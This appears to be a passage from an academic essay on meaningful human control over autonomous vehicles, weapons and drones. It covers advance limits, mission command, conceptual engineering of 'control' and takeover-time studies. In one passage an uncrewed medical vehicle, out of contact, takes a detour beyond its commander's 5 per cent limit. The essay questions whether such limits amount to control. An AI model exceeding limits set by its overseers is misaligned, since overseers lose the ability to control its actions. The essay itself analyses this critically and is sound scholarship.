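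As a remedy, Calvert and colleagues suggest that each truck should follow the leader only while the leader's plan is compatible with its own driver's. A truck bound for the port would then have left at the correct exit by itself. They admit that adding automation to increase human control sounds paradoxical. The paradox mostly disappears because the driver would exercise her control earlier, when she entered the destination.

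### Trusting the design

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), which compares US policies on autonomous weapons and self-driving vehicles, uses "indirect control" in a different sense. Direct control is how far a machine depends on a person while it is working, for instance whether an operator can override it. Firlej and Taeihagh call this a "finger on the button" for weapons and "hands on the wheel" for vehicles. Indirect control is how far people can trust the machine's performance. It comes from the design, and people establish it by testing the hardware and software and, for weapons, by a legal review before use. John's control of the platoon would probably count as direct, since he exercises it on the road.

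The military directive on human judgment calls for both kinds of control. In its 2018 guidance, however, the Transportation Department no longer assumes that a vehicle has a human driver. The department treats safety drivers in road tests mainly as a secondary safeguard and expects developers to rely on them less as the technology improves.

The line between the two kinds is not always clear. Firlej and Taeihagh describe two weapons that each pick a specific target after a person chooses the initial set of targets. Nobody can then override Weapon A, while an operator has very little time to override Weapon B. They ask whether a human really controls Weapon B. If the time is shorter than the operator's reaction time, she has no more influence over Weapon B than over Weapon A, and the outcome depends on how well people designed and tested the weapon.

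It is odd to call trust a form of control, though, because people sometimes trust bad machines and distrust good ones. Firlej and Taeihagh mean trust based on evidence that a machine is reliable and predictable, but even well-founded trust isn't enough. The retired engineer in the previous section had excellent grounds for trusting the delivery robot but no control over it. People gain control from test results only if they can act on them by changing the machine, restricting its use or refusing to release it. The results are also less informative if the software keeps learning, because the machine may behave differently a year after the tests.

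### Limits on place, time and target

Wood (2026) argues that a person can control a weapon that selects and attacks targets while nobody is able to watch or stop it. He points out that soldiers already use weapons they can't call back, such as anti-tank mines and fire-and-forget missiles. He argues that defining meaningful control as human supervision of every attack would amount to a ban, because these weapons would fail the requirement, and so would defensive systems that have to shoot down missiles faster than anyone can react.

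A soldier who lays a mine has some control over what it will destroy that week, but much less over what it will destroy in ten years. The mine may still be armed then, and children may be playing where tanks once drove.

Wood's own argument relies on limits, including time limits, that each rule out some of the things a weapon could do. If the person deploying the weapon understands it and rules out enough of those things, whatever it does afterwards falls within what she chose, and it carries out her will even though she has lost contact with it. Some limits come from the hardware. A weapon with a single grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away.

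An officer also sets limits for each mission. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors that can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a tractor. A careful officer would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still operating. She could also have it switch itself off after an hour, require several sensors to agree before it fires, or program it never to attack anything bearing certain markings. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people define a weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. He thinks meaningful control requires people in the policy loop but does not require them in the firing loop.

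Some of these limits rule out an outcome, while others only make it less likely. The five-mile range protects the distant city whatever happens. Attacking at night protects farmers only if they stay at home, and a farmer might go out to bring in his crop before it rains.

Like Article 36, Wood thinks people can lack control while remaining in the firing loop. He says an officer who simply defers to a program's recommended targets has offloaded her will to it, although no strike happens without her. An officer who sets careful limits and then loses contact with a weapon may have more control than one who presses a button for every shot, whereas the ability definition implies that the officer pressing the button has more.

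This argument is persuasive, but it is more about how people use machines than which machines they use. An officer could accept a planning program's suggested limits without reading them, offloading her will before the weapon leaves the ground, while another could check every recommended target thoroughly. Wood allows for the second possibility, since he says that design and training affect whether a decision-support program empowers its users.

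Wood's account is less clear about what the officer controls. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his weapon, though not over where the bullets land, and is using that control negligently. Elsewhere he says that competence is essential, and that a system is under meaningful control if its user can reasonably foresee what it will do and knows how to narrow the possibilities. The man firing into the air may know his gun well, but he can't foresee whom he will hit, and people who demand control over weapons surely care where the bullets land. The anti-tank example is more convincing because the limits the officer sets also make the outcome predictable.

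### From control to command

Two proposals with the same name recommend talking about command instead of control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) begins with machines that people can't usefully supervise. A program that defends a network against cyberattack may act too fast for anyone to follow, and an underwater vehicle crossing an ocean may do so little that nobody can keep paying attention. Devitt proposes that a commander authorise such a machine's actions beforehand in an "advance control directive". The idea comes from the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

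The commander would prepare by working through the mission with technical and legal experts in a simulation, which can slow down the cyberattack or speed up the ocean crossing until a person can follow it. The directive would then record, among other things:

- what the machine can do and where it is vulnerable
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
- the missions it may carry out, and within what limits
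- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- which of its functions the manufacturer answers for, and which the commander does

Devitt acknowledges a weakness of the medical model. There is a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition can change quickly and it is very hard to discuss every possibility in enough depth. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that it won't change its mind or depart from what they authorised.

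A machine that sticks to its instructions is no help if they no longer fit the situation. A doctor or relative interpreting a patient's advance directive may notice that the patient never had this situation in mind, but when a machine is out of contact, nobody is there to interpret the commander's instructions.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would have the machine interpret the commander's instructions. They base this on mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army and is now practiced by many Western forces. The commander states a mission's purpose, desired result and limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Devitt's directive sets out in advance what a machine may do in a range of scenarios, whereas Hepworth and colleagues would delegate authority to the machine, which could even divide its task and delegate the parts to other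 machines.

They think "control" is the wrong word for this relationship because they define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require neither, so the disagreement is partly about definitions.

Their main illustration is a story about an uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks it to notify him with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without a reply. He learns of this partway through and approves. Hepworth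 and colleagues present the detour as mission command working as it should.

The detour may well have been the right decision, but the commander approved it too late to control it. It was within the vehicle's orders if someone had authorised the vehicle in advance to exceed its limits when it lost contact. If the vehicle itself decided that the limit no longer applied, then the limit hadn't ruled anything out, and Wood's argument for control without supervision fails in this case. The commander could have avoided the uncertainty by adding an instruction such as "If you can't reach me, take any detour of up to 10 per cent." A human subordinate might not need that instruction, because a commander can rely on shared training and mutual trust. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines, and that a commander can only have confidence in how a machine will perform.

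Command makes it easier to say who is responsible. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility. The chain shows who took part, but not whether any of them could have foreseen or prevented what happened. Devitt uses the term "cooked apple" for a competent soldier who has lost his understanding of the situation and his power to act because his role in a complex system has been diminished. She doesn't think he is responsible for his decisions. She also says that a commander who was given only partial information to suit someone else's agenda could not be morally responsible for what they signed.

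### When conditions change after release

The main objection to advance control is that conditions can change once the machine has gone. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences. Careful planning mainly helps with the first, carelessness. The second is ignorance that reasonable care would not have cured, and the third is indeterminacy, where the result still depends on events that haven't happened or choices that nobody has made yet.

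The other two causes matter more for AI systems that adapt to their surroundings, since their later behaviour depends on what they encounter. Van de Poel recommends monitoring how such systems change and keeping the ability to reverse the changes, for example by storing earlier versions. Wood avoids this part of the problem by assuming that the weapons he discusses don't learn in the field.

Even a machine that never learns can encounter something unexpected, such as a tractor. Wood replies that nobody ever has full control over outcomes. Circumstances can change after a soldier fires a bullet and before it lands, and a grenade thrown at enemy soldiers in a building may kill a civilian the thrower couldn't see. In his view, the thrower still controls the grenade, because if unforeseen conditions took away control, even a gust of wind would do so.

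The reply shows that control doesn't require certainty. But a bullet lands almost at once, and an autonomous weapon may operate for hours. Suppose tractors enter an area at random, once every 50 hours on average, and the weapon attacks any that it meets. The chance that it meets at least one within t hours is

1 − e^(−t/50)

This comes to about 2 per cent for a one-hour mission and 38 per cent for a 24-hour one. An officer who limits the mission to an hour therefore greatly reduces the risk, and her choice is a form of control. On Shepherd's measure, which counts how often a plan succeeds across varied circumstances, she scores 0.98 for avoiding tractors, compared with 0.62 if she lets the weapon run all day. But her choice doesn't determine whether a tractor will arrive during that hour, and if one does, she can't save the driver.

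The kind of monitoring van de Poel recommends would come too late for that driver, but it could lead the army to shorten the next mission or choose another area. So an organisation can have no control over a mission after releasing the weapon, yet still control how it uses the weapon in general.

### A drone in a storm

Amara works for a company that delivers medicines by drone. One calm afternoon, with no storm forecast, she sends a drone over a ridge. The drone has no radio link on the other side. The company's engineers have programmed it to turn back if the wind reaches 12 metres per second, and Tom, the operations manager, has approved the rule.

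A storm breaks when the drone is 12 km from home, and it faces a direct headwind on the way back. The drone flies at 20 metres per second relative to the air and has enough charge left for 25 minutes, or 1,500 seconds.

distance it can cover against a wind of 12 m/s = (20 − 12) × 1,500 = 12,000 m

distance it can cover against a wind of 15 m/s = (20 − 15) × 1,500 = 7,500 m

Under the engineers' rule, the drone would barely have made it home in a wind of 12 metres per second, but this wind is blowing at 15. The drone turns back, runs out of power 4.5 km from home and crashes through the roof of a greenhouse.

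| Account of control | Who has control once the storm breaks? |
|---|---|
| Operating definition | No person, because the software is flying the drone |
| Ability definition | Nobody, because nobody can reach the drone |
| Causal definition | Amara, Tom and the engineers, thanks to the words "or has been" |
| Indirect control, as in the platoon | Nobody, because nobody is guiding the drone through another machine |
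| Control by design, in Firlej and Taeihagh's typology | The engineers, to the extent that they tested the drone in such winds |
| Advance limits, as Wood defends them | Amara, if she understood the drone and its limits, though not over where it comes down |
| Devitt's advance control directive | Tom, if he knew the drone's weaknesses and what he signed covers storms like this one |
| Mission command, as Hepworth and colleagues propose it | Whoever gave the drone its task, as long as it acts within that person's intent |

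Amara had some control over the risk because she chose when to launch. The forecast was for calm weather, so she took only a small risk. If it had warned of a storm, she would have had the same power to wait, but would have deserved much more of the blame for launching anyway.

The engineers could also have had control over the landing. If they had programmed the drone to land in the nearest empty field once the wind reached 12 metres per second, it would probably have landed safely in this storm and most others, because it would no longer have needed enough power to get home. Like the demolition crew, the engineers would have controlled the result beforehand, even without knowing that a storm was coming. Their actual rule made the result depend on the strength of the wind, which they couldn't control.

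Under mission command, the drone might have decided on its own to land early. Amara could claim some control over that landing if she had good evidence that the drone usually makes such decisions well. If it had picked an empty field by chance, she would just have been lucky.

The company can ground its other drones that evening and rewrite the rule. If it keeps the rule and a second drone comes down in the same way, Tom will find it hard to argue that the weather was the cause.

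## Can a definition of control be judged by its purpose?

Eight accounts of control start from the same facts but disagree about who controlled the drone that hit the greenhouse. One way to choose between them is to ask what people want a definition of control to do. Amoroso and Tamburrini take this approach in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*. States have agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but not on what kind of control this requires, so Amoroso and Tamburrini treat "meaningful human control" as a placeholder and derive its meaning from the ethical and legal concerns behind the demand for it.

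### The argument from function

Van de Poel finds four questions behind recent attempts to revise concepts. What is the dominant conception at present? What functions does the concept have, or should it have? Where does it fall short? What new conception would do better? For self-driving cars, he takes the answers from Veluwenkamp's 2025 paper. Together with a general principle that Veluwenkamp and colleagues defend, they yield this argument:

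1. For autonomous systems, control has two functions: to lower the risk that people impose on others, and to allow appropriate attributions of responsibility.
2. The best conception of control in a given context is the one that best fulfils the functions of control there.
3. Designing a system for operational control doesn't fulfil these functions satisfactorily.
4. Designing it for meaningful human control fulfils them better.
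5. So people should use meaningful human control as their conception of control for these systems.

A definition of control can lower risk by shaping how a system is designed. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven describe a hierarchy in which designers translate a value, such as responsibility, into a norm, such as "a human must control the outcome", and then translate the norm into technical requirements. The requirements depend on what "control" means in the norm, and if it means direct causal influence, no autonomous weapon can meet them.

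Himmelreich (2019) answers the argument against autonomous weapons by re-examining the notion of control. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven quote his definition, in which an outcome tracks a person's decisions if there is an order the person can give such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if the person gave it, and in none of them if the person didn't. An autonomous weapon could meet this requirement.

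Whether Amara controlled the drone's crash depends on which situations count as "relevantly similar". If they all include the storm, the drone crashes whenever she launches it and never when she doesn't, so she controlled the crash. If they are afternoons with a calm forecast, the drone nearly always gets home, so she didn't control it. Shepherd's measure of control also leaves this choice of situations open.

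The argument also has a gap, because premise 4 compares meaningful human control only with operational control. Other candidates include Himmelreich's conception and the control through advance limits that Wood defends for weapons. The conclusion that meaningful human control is the best conception available follows only if it is better than these too.

A property can also be a bad design target without being badly defined. A car designed only for top speed would be dangerous, but that doesn't make the definition of speed wrong. A defender can fairly reply that people demand control in order to protect pedestrians, whereas nobody demands speed for that reason. This reply depends on premise 1 being right about what control is for.

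### Useful concepts and true ones

Premise 2 expresses the pragmatic approach to conceptual engineering, which begins with the function a concept should have in some context and looks for the conception that fulfils it best. The rival, metaphysical approach chooses the concepts that best fit the structure of reality, or "carve nature at its joints". For example, zoologists class whales as mammals because they share their ancestry with mammals, even if fishermen would find it more convenient to class them as fish. Veluwenkamp and colleagues accept that the metaphysical approach suits our intuitions about scientific concepts.

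They think the pragmatic approach suits control better. Someone behind the wheel with adaptive cruise control on may have causal control of the car but lack meaningful human control of it. Both descriptions can be true, so we can't choose between them on truth alone. A supporter of the metaphysical approach could answer that one of them marks a deeper division in the world. Kalman's definition of complete controllability, from control engineering, is a candidate, since whether a machine meets it doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. But that division is between kinds of machine, so it doesn't separate people who are responsible for a crash from people who aren't.

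The pragmatic approach is also risky, because a false belief can be useful. Suppose passengers fasten their seat belts more often when a taxi company tells them that they control its driverless cars, although the cars have no wheel, pedals or stop button. A definition under which passengers have control would then reduce injuries, but it would still be a bad definition.

The obvious fix is to judge a definition by the effects of machines and people meeting its conditions, and to ignore the effects of believing that they do. The taxi company's definition then loses its advantage, because being a passenger does not make anyone safer. The fix also brings the two approaches closer together, because whether meeting a condition lowers risk depends on facts about brakes, sensors and human attention that wording cannot change.

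### What is control for?

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven recommend finding out what function a concept has now before deciding whether it should have a different one. One method, which they take from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, starts with a basic case. Fricker's basic case of blame is one person telling another, with feeling, that the other has wronged them. She concludes that the purpose of this kind of blame is to make the wrongdoer see things partly from the wronged person's side. She then tests the idea by checking whether other kinds of blame, such as blaming oneself, derive from the basic case. The alternative is to study a concept's history, which may work better if no single case is basic or if the concept met a need that people no longer have.

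A natural basic case of control is a driver with both hands on the wheel. People in a car often want to know who has control so that they know whom to alert. If the car is heading for a child, the passengers need the person who can stop it now, and knowing that an engineer in another city understands the software perfectly doesn't help them. The ability definition of operational control serves this purpose well, at least once it includes a deadline, while meaningful human control serves it badly.

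Premise 1 therefore leaves out at least one function. Van de Poel adds in a footnote that control in this context also seems to have the function of guiding design choices. The more functions there are, the less likely it is that a single conception will be best at all of them.

It may also be unfair to call operational control defective. Hopster and Löhr argue in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* that people who revise concepts are often adapting them to new conditions rather than fixing a defect. Control seems to be such a case. In an ordinary car, the person who steers can usually also stop the car and understands it well enough to deserve blame for driving it badly. "Whoever is driving" was therefore the right description of the person in all these roles until automation divided them among several people.

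Premise 3 has a further weakness, because it expects one condition to do the work of several. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, give three conditions for blame:

- The agent is a moral agent, meaning one that can recognise moral considerations and act on them.
- The agent had causal control, meaning that it performed the action or caused the consequence.
- The agent knew, or should have known, that the action was wrong or would have morally unacceptable consequences.

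Even someone who meets all three may have a justification or an excuse. For example, a person who promises to help a friend move, but breaks the promise because their own mother needs urgent care, has done nothing wrong.

This list uses a very thin notion of control, but as a whole it can still lead to fair verdicts. Herzberg helped to cause the collision, but that alone would not make her blameworthy. Meaningful human control already includes a requirement about understanding, so it unsurprisingly works better than operational control alone for attributing responsibility. A fair comparison would be between meaningful human control and operational control combined with a knowledge condition and the usual excuses, but the argument from function doesn't make it.

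### Changing the subject

Some critics object that supporters of meaningful human control are no longer talking about control. The philosopher Sally Haslanger describes the general risk as giving "answers to questions that weren't being asked".

Veluwenkamp and colleagues reply that when machines act autonomously, people should be interested in conceptions of control that have the right relation to responsibility. They count only these conceptions as on topic, and argue that meaningful human control is the best of them. On this view, meaningful human control is a new answer to the old question. Similarly, a conception of marriage that includes same-sex couples keeps marriage's function of giving close relationships a special status, and serves it better.

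Sameness of function gives this reply only limited support. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven assume that two precise meanings belong to the same topic, roughly, if they fulfil the same function. This is too generous, because even the manufacturer's definition of control as holding an insurance policy would serve both functions in premise 1 to some degree. Insurers charge dangerous drivers more, and insurance helps to settle who answers for the damage. Veluwenkamp and colleagues make the more cautious claim that playing the same role is sometimes a reason to count two conceptions as on topic.

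In every plausible example of control, somebody's choices make a difference to what the machine does. Insurance lacks this feature. A new conception of control should keep it if it is still to be about control. Meaningful human control has this feature if the person who satisfies the tracing condition could have acted on the system at some stage, as Uber's engineers could. It lacks this feature if understanding the machine and holding the right job title are enough to satisfy the condition, as they seemed to be for the engineer whom the robot company hired as its "responsible person". The charge of changing the subject therefore applies only to this second version of the theory.

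Van de Poel points out that if we judge concepts by their functions, a change of subject doesn't in itself discredit the work. New subjects can be valuable. Fricker, for example, introduced epistemic injustice as a new concept because no existing one captured the wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers.

The harm comes when someone makes a promise using the old word in its new sense. Suppose a town agrees to a trial of self-driving cars because the operator assures residents that the cars will be "under human control". The residents take this to mean that somebody can stop the cars. The operator means that the cars meet the tracking and tracing conditions. Nobody can stop them once they have set off. The cars may be safer than the residents expected, but the operator has still misled the residents.

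### Can control still explain blame?

Another objection is that if "control" just means whatever makes blame fair, the definition is circular, and a court can't cite control as a reason for blame.

That objection fails because the reason for choosing a definition is not part of its content. Legislators set a blood alcohol limit because drivers above it tend to be dangerous, but a police officer can measure a driver's blood alcohol without first deciding whether that driver was dangerous. Philosophers could likewise choose conditions for control because those conditions usually identify people whom it is fair to blame. The definition is not circular as long as a court can check the conditions without already knowing whom to blame.

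Drunk driving is wrong because it is dangerous, however, and the alcohol limit is just a convenient sign of the danger. A definition of control chosen for its function may similarly work as a test of whether blame is fair without explaining why it is. The explanation would lie in the conditions themselves, for example that an engineer understood what the software would do and could have changed it. The word "control" is only a shorter way to refer to those conditions.

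This loss is tolerable. It would be more serious if people adjusted the definition until it matched the blame they already wanted to assign, because they could then never use it to correct their judgments. For example, if the public is too quick to blame safety drivers, a definition adjusted to match that blame will count the drivers as having been in control.

Veluwenkamp and colleagues face this difficulty in discussing *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about the harm social media companies do to their users. As they describe it, the film portrays the developers as ordinary people who are caught up in something bigger and don't control the algorithms. One might infer that the developers aren't to blame. Since it also seems wrong to blame the users or the algorithms, there appears to be a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp and colleagues count this as a conflict between the engineering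 conception of control and our moral judgments.

But developers who can rewrite an algorithm are physically capable of intervening in it, so the ability definition already implies that they had control. This case therefore gives no reason to replace that definition. If the developers seem less blameworthy than their managers, this may be because they had little say in what the company built. That possible excuse is worth discussing openly, which is harder to do if it is already part of the meaning of "control".

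The same temptation exists outside the debate about machines. Shoemaker (2022) notes in *Empathic Control?* that philosophers have long thought responsibility requires control, by which they have almost always meant voluntary control, an exercise of choice or will. But people also seem responsible for some attitudes they never chose, such as contempt for a colleague. Many philosophers now say that people control such attitudes, if at all, through their judgments about what is good or bad. Shoemaker calls this evaluative control.

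This may well be a real kind of control. But if philosophers add a new kind whenever someone seems responsible without having any of the existing ones, the claim that responsibility requires control becomes impossible to refute. It also stops protecting people from blame, because it never rules out blaming someone whom others are determined to blame. Each new kind therefore needs support beyond the judgment of responsibility it was introduced to justify, such as evidence that people who have it can prevent more harm.

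### The crash and the car

In the versions that van de Poel quotes, operational control is control of an outcome, while meaningful human control is control of a system. Such definitions don't obviously compete, since someone can accept both in cases where a person has only one kind of control. For example, a pedestrian who steps into the road influences whether a crash happens without having meaningful human control of the car. An engineer may have meaningful human control of a car but no influence on whether lightning strikes it.

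The two definitions suit different purposes. A licensing office assesses a car without a crash to explain, so it needs a definition that applies to systems. A court dealing with a particular death needs to know who controlled that event. The ability definition is a closer alternative to meaningful human control, because both apply to systems and they can disagree about whether the same person controls the same car.

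Supporters of meaningful human control could also offer it as a definition of control over outcomes, but they would need a rule for when controlling a system means controlling an outcome. Suppose a car's chief engineer meets every condition for meaningful human control of the car, but it kills a cyclist in one of the rare failures that the tracking condition allows. If controlling the car means controlling everything it does, the engineer controlled a death that occurred because the car did not do what she had reason to want. If it doesn't, the definition leaves open who controlled the death, which is the event people want to blame someone for.

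A sensible rule would be that she controlled the failures she could have foreseen and prevented. This rule again requires an ability to influence the outcome, much as operational control does, and adds a requirement about knowledge.

### When the purposes conflict

The two functions in premise 1 may favour different arrangements. For example, a town might have to choose between two versions of an automated shuttle, one with an attendant who can brake and one with sealed controls. The controls are sealed because tests show that attendants cause more collisions by braking needlessly than they prevent.

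| Over ten years | With attendants | With sealed controls |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 6 | 2 |
| Deaths for which someone deserves blame | 4 | 0 |

The four blameworthy deaths occur because well-trained and rested attendants ignore obvious hazards. The two deaths with sealed controls are accidents that nobody could have foreseen, even with careful testing.

If the second function of control is to ensure that someone is to blame for each death, the attendants serve it better. But a town that chose them for that reason would be accepting four extra deaths to have four people to blame. No reasonable council would do that, so this can't be the right way to understand the function.

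Veluwenkamp and Hindriks offer a better approach, which denies that responsibility gaps exist. Sometimes nobody is to blame because the harm was an accident. In other cases someone is indirectly to blame for an earlier choice, as drunk drivers are. On this view, attributing responsibility appropriately means blaming the people who deserve it and nobody else. The sealed shuttles meet this standard because nobody deserves or receives blame.

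This removes the conflict, but it also removes a popular reason for wanting meaningful human control, which was to ensure that someone is always responsible for what a machine does. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks therefore focus on risk instead of blame. They use "control gap" to mean a mismatch between the causal control that an agent exercises and the moral control that it should have, or should at least imitate. A self-driving car, for example, can cause a death but can't weigh moral considerations as a human driver can. Such gaps put people in danger, so there is a duty to close them and reduce the risk to a morally acceptable level.

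They suggest four ways to do this: giving artificial agents moral agency, providing meaningful human control, safety engineering and social control. Human control is only one of the four, and if engineers could make a machine safe enough without it, lowering risk would not be a reason to insist on it. An argument for human control in particular has to rest on something other than risk.

People do have other purposes. Consider a program that estimates how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime if released early.

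| Purpose of human control | Who would need control of the decision |
|---|---|
| Fewer mistakes | Whoever makes the decisions more accurate, which might be no one |
| Someone to answer for the decision | An official with the time and information to reject the program's estimate |
| Respect for the prisoner's dignity | A person who makes the final decision, even if the program is more accurate |
| A fair procedure | The prisoner, who must be able to see the estimate and challenge it |
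| Public trust | Anyone whose presence reassures people, even if that person changes nothing |

No single arrangement is guaranteed to satisfy all of these purposes. A judge who makes every final decision may respect prisoners' dignity but make more mistakes than the program. Letting prisoners challenge their estimates may be fair even if the challenges never improve accuracy. Public trust differs from the other purposes because the mere appearance of control can secure it. A prison service could gain trust by putting an official in the room and calling the decisions human, even if the official had no influence over them.

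Premise 2 doesn't help when one conception of control is best for dignity and another for accuracy, because "the conception that best fulfils the functions of control" then has no definite meaning. Somebody has to decide how much each purpose matters, and that decision can't be derived from a theory of concepts.

### Can anyone redesign control?

Van de Poel adds a limit to what conceptual engineers can do. He calls a concept specific if it has a well-defined function in a particular practice, and generic if people use it in many practices or for many purposes. Control is one of his main examples of a generic concept. Besides its uses in engineering and ethics, it appears in political theory, where citizens control a government, and in Martha Nussbaum's list of basic human capabilities, which includes control over one's environment. He argues that philosophers can redesign specific concepts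 but not generic ones, for four reasons:

- A generic concept has no clear function against which to judge a new version.
- It is so closely connected with other concepts that nobody can change it alone.
- Nobody has enough influence over how the public uses it.
- It is unclear who would have the authority to change it.

He compares this to the difference between a car and a transport system. Engineers can design a car from scratch, but they can only intervene in a transport system that already exists.

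Van de Poel's best example is brain death. From the 1950s, mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after all brain activity had stopped, and doctors didn't know whether to regard such patients as alive. A Harvard committee introduced the concept of brain death to settle practical questions, such as how to treat patients in an irreversible coma and whether surgeons could take their organs for transplants. He thinks the committee succeeded because it didn't try to work out a general account of life or death.

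He regards meaningful human control as a specific concept too, although elsewhere in the paper he presents it as a new conception of control for self-driving cars. The difference between a concept and a conception matters here because only a rival conception would have to replace operational control. Veluwenkamp and colleagues also intend meaningful human control to apply only locally. It refers to a system's designers and users, so it would make little sense to ask whether a person has meaningful human control of her own arm.

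"Meaningful human control" may be too generic for the argument from function. Van de Poel counts a concept as generic if it has either many uses or no well-defined function, and he says that the difference between generic and specific concepts is a matter of degree. People apply "meaningful human control" to cars, weapons and medical programs, for purposes that can conflict, so it is much broader than brain death, though narrower than control in general. The argument would work better for a more specific concept, such as "the control a company must have before it may test a car on public roads". A regulator could say which risks that requirement was meant to reduce, and could revise it without affecting how armies talk about weapons.

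Van de Poel's point about connected concepts also raises a problem for the first premise, which takes responsibility as fixed and looks for a conception of control that fits it. Himmelreich and Köhler argue that the responsibility gap itself calls for conceptual engineering. If they are right, we could revise the concept of responsibility instead of the concept of control. For example, a society might decide that a company is responsible for whatever its machines do, even if nobody there could have foreseen it.

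If both concepts are open to revision, agreement between them is very weak evidence that either is right, because they can be revised to fit each other and both still be wrong. Anyone revising them needs to check them against facts that don't depend on how the terms are defined, such as how many people get hurt, or what a particular person knew and was able to do.

### One concept or several?

If control has many purposes, perhaps it should be split into several concepts. Van de Poel quotes the philosopher Jennifer Nado, who thinks that many ordinary concepts are "multitaskers", and that a concept with many roles is likely to serve none of them very well. People might do better with several concepts, each made for one of those roles.

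In the Tempe case, this would mean asking separately who was steering, who could have stopped the car in time, who could have changed the braking rule, and who understood what the software would do. Each question has a fairly clear answer, or would with enough evidence.

Van de Poel agrees that several concepts can be useful but thinks people still need the general one, because it lets them approach a new situation before anyone has made a special concept for it. When a software agent starts booking flights with its owner's credit card, "Who controls this thing?" is a good first question. The general concept also gives rise to more specific ones, connects different practices, and supports other ideas such as democracy and autonomy.

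Another problem with splitting control into parts is that different people may satisfy different parts. Vasquez could stop the car, but only an engineer could change its braking rule, and the engineer wasn't in a position to stop the car that evening. A manager could ground the fleet but might not have understood the software. An inspector with a list of separate concepts could tick every item even though no one person had enough knowledge and power to prevent the crash. The later versions of the tracing condition help because they require one person to have both understanding and the ability to act.

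A good set of specific concepts would therefore need a rule about how they fit together. For example, the rule could require that whoever is expected to stop the car also knows when it is likely to fail. People could then use the general word "control" as they do in everyday speech, to raise the question.

### Who gets to choose?

People may have no reason to accept the concepts that conceptual engineers offer them, which philosophers call the authority problem. Van de Poel thinks this problem is milder for specific concepts, because they have an agreed function and often come from a profession with some authority on the subject. His examples include the Harvard committee and the International Astronomical Union, which defined "planet".

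This is less reassuring for cars. Astronomers had little money at stake in the definition of a planet, and their decision had no effect on Pluto itself. The professionals who know most about automated driving often work for companies that could be liable for millions under some definitions of control. Pedestrians have as much at stake but usually have no say in which definition is chosen.

Elected legislatures may seem better placed to define "control", since voters can demand a different definition. A legislature can also define the word for a single law without telling anyone how to use it elsewhere, which makes the definition specific in Van de Poel's sense. His warning is about generic concepts, which he thinks governments could not try to redesign without acting in a technocratic and ultimately authoritarian way.

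A definition of control should not hide a real disagreement. Van de Poel illustrates this mistake with a dispute about liberty. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed an account of liberty that reduces its conflicts with justice, and Bernard Williams objected that this suppresses a real political disagreement. Similarly, if a car counts as being under human control whenever its design is safe and its makers are fairly answerable, the definition rules out the complaint that the new cars are safer but people have less control over them. Some people will want to make that complaint, and they may be right.

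## Do people who are able to intervene do so in time?

Requiring human control can lower risk only if the person in control prevents harm. On the ability definition, a safety driver controls a car because she could brake. But to protect anyone, she has to notice the danger, act early enough and do something that helps. Psychologists have tested people at each of these stages, mostly in cars.

### How long a takeover takes

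Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In most of these experiments, a person sat in a driving simulator while software drove. When an alert sounded or a hazard appeared, the researchers timed how long the person took to brake, steer or press a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

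Much of this variation depends on how much time people have. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds when the situation was urgent and 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable risk of a collision or at least 15 seconds to avoid one. People with more time may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first, so they may be able to take over faster than they do. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, cite takeover times of two to 26 seconds as a challenge for designers. But as Wang and Zhou note in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), those times came from noncritical takeovers, so they are weak evidence of how quickly people take over in emergencies.

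Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, instead of less | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task hands-free, instead of no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
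| An alert, instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| An audible or vibrating alert, instead of a purely visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for audible or vibrating alerts each come from five or fewer experiments.

Their statistical model can give a rough prediction for a driver in Vasquez's position. Its baseline is 2.15 seconds, for someone doing a visual task in a highly automated car who hears an alert in an urgent situation. Partial automation, which requires the driver to watch the road, multiplies this by 0.75, and the lack of an audible alert multiplies it by 1.24:

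2.15 × 0.75 × 1.24 ≈ 2.0 seconds

That is at the lower end of the two to four seconds that the NTSB thought an attentive driver would have had in Tempe, but Vasquez looked down for about five seconds. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on such extreme cases, not on the mean, and decline to recommend a safe amount of time.

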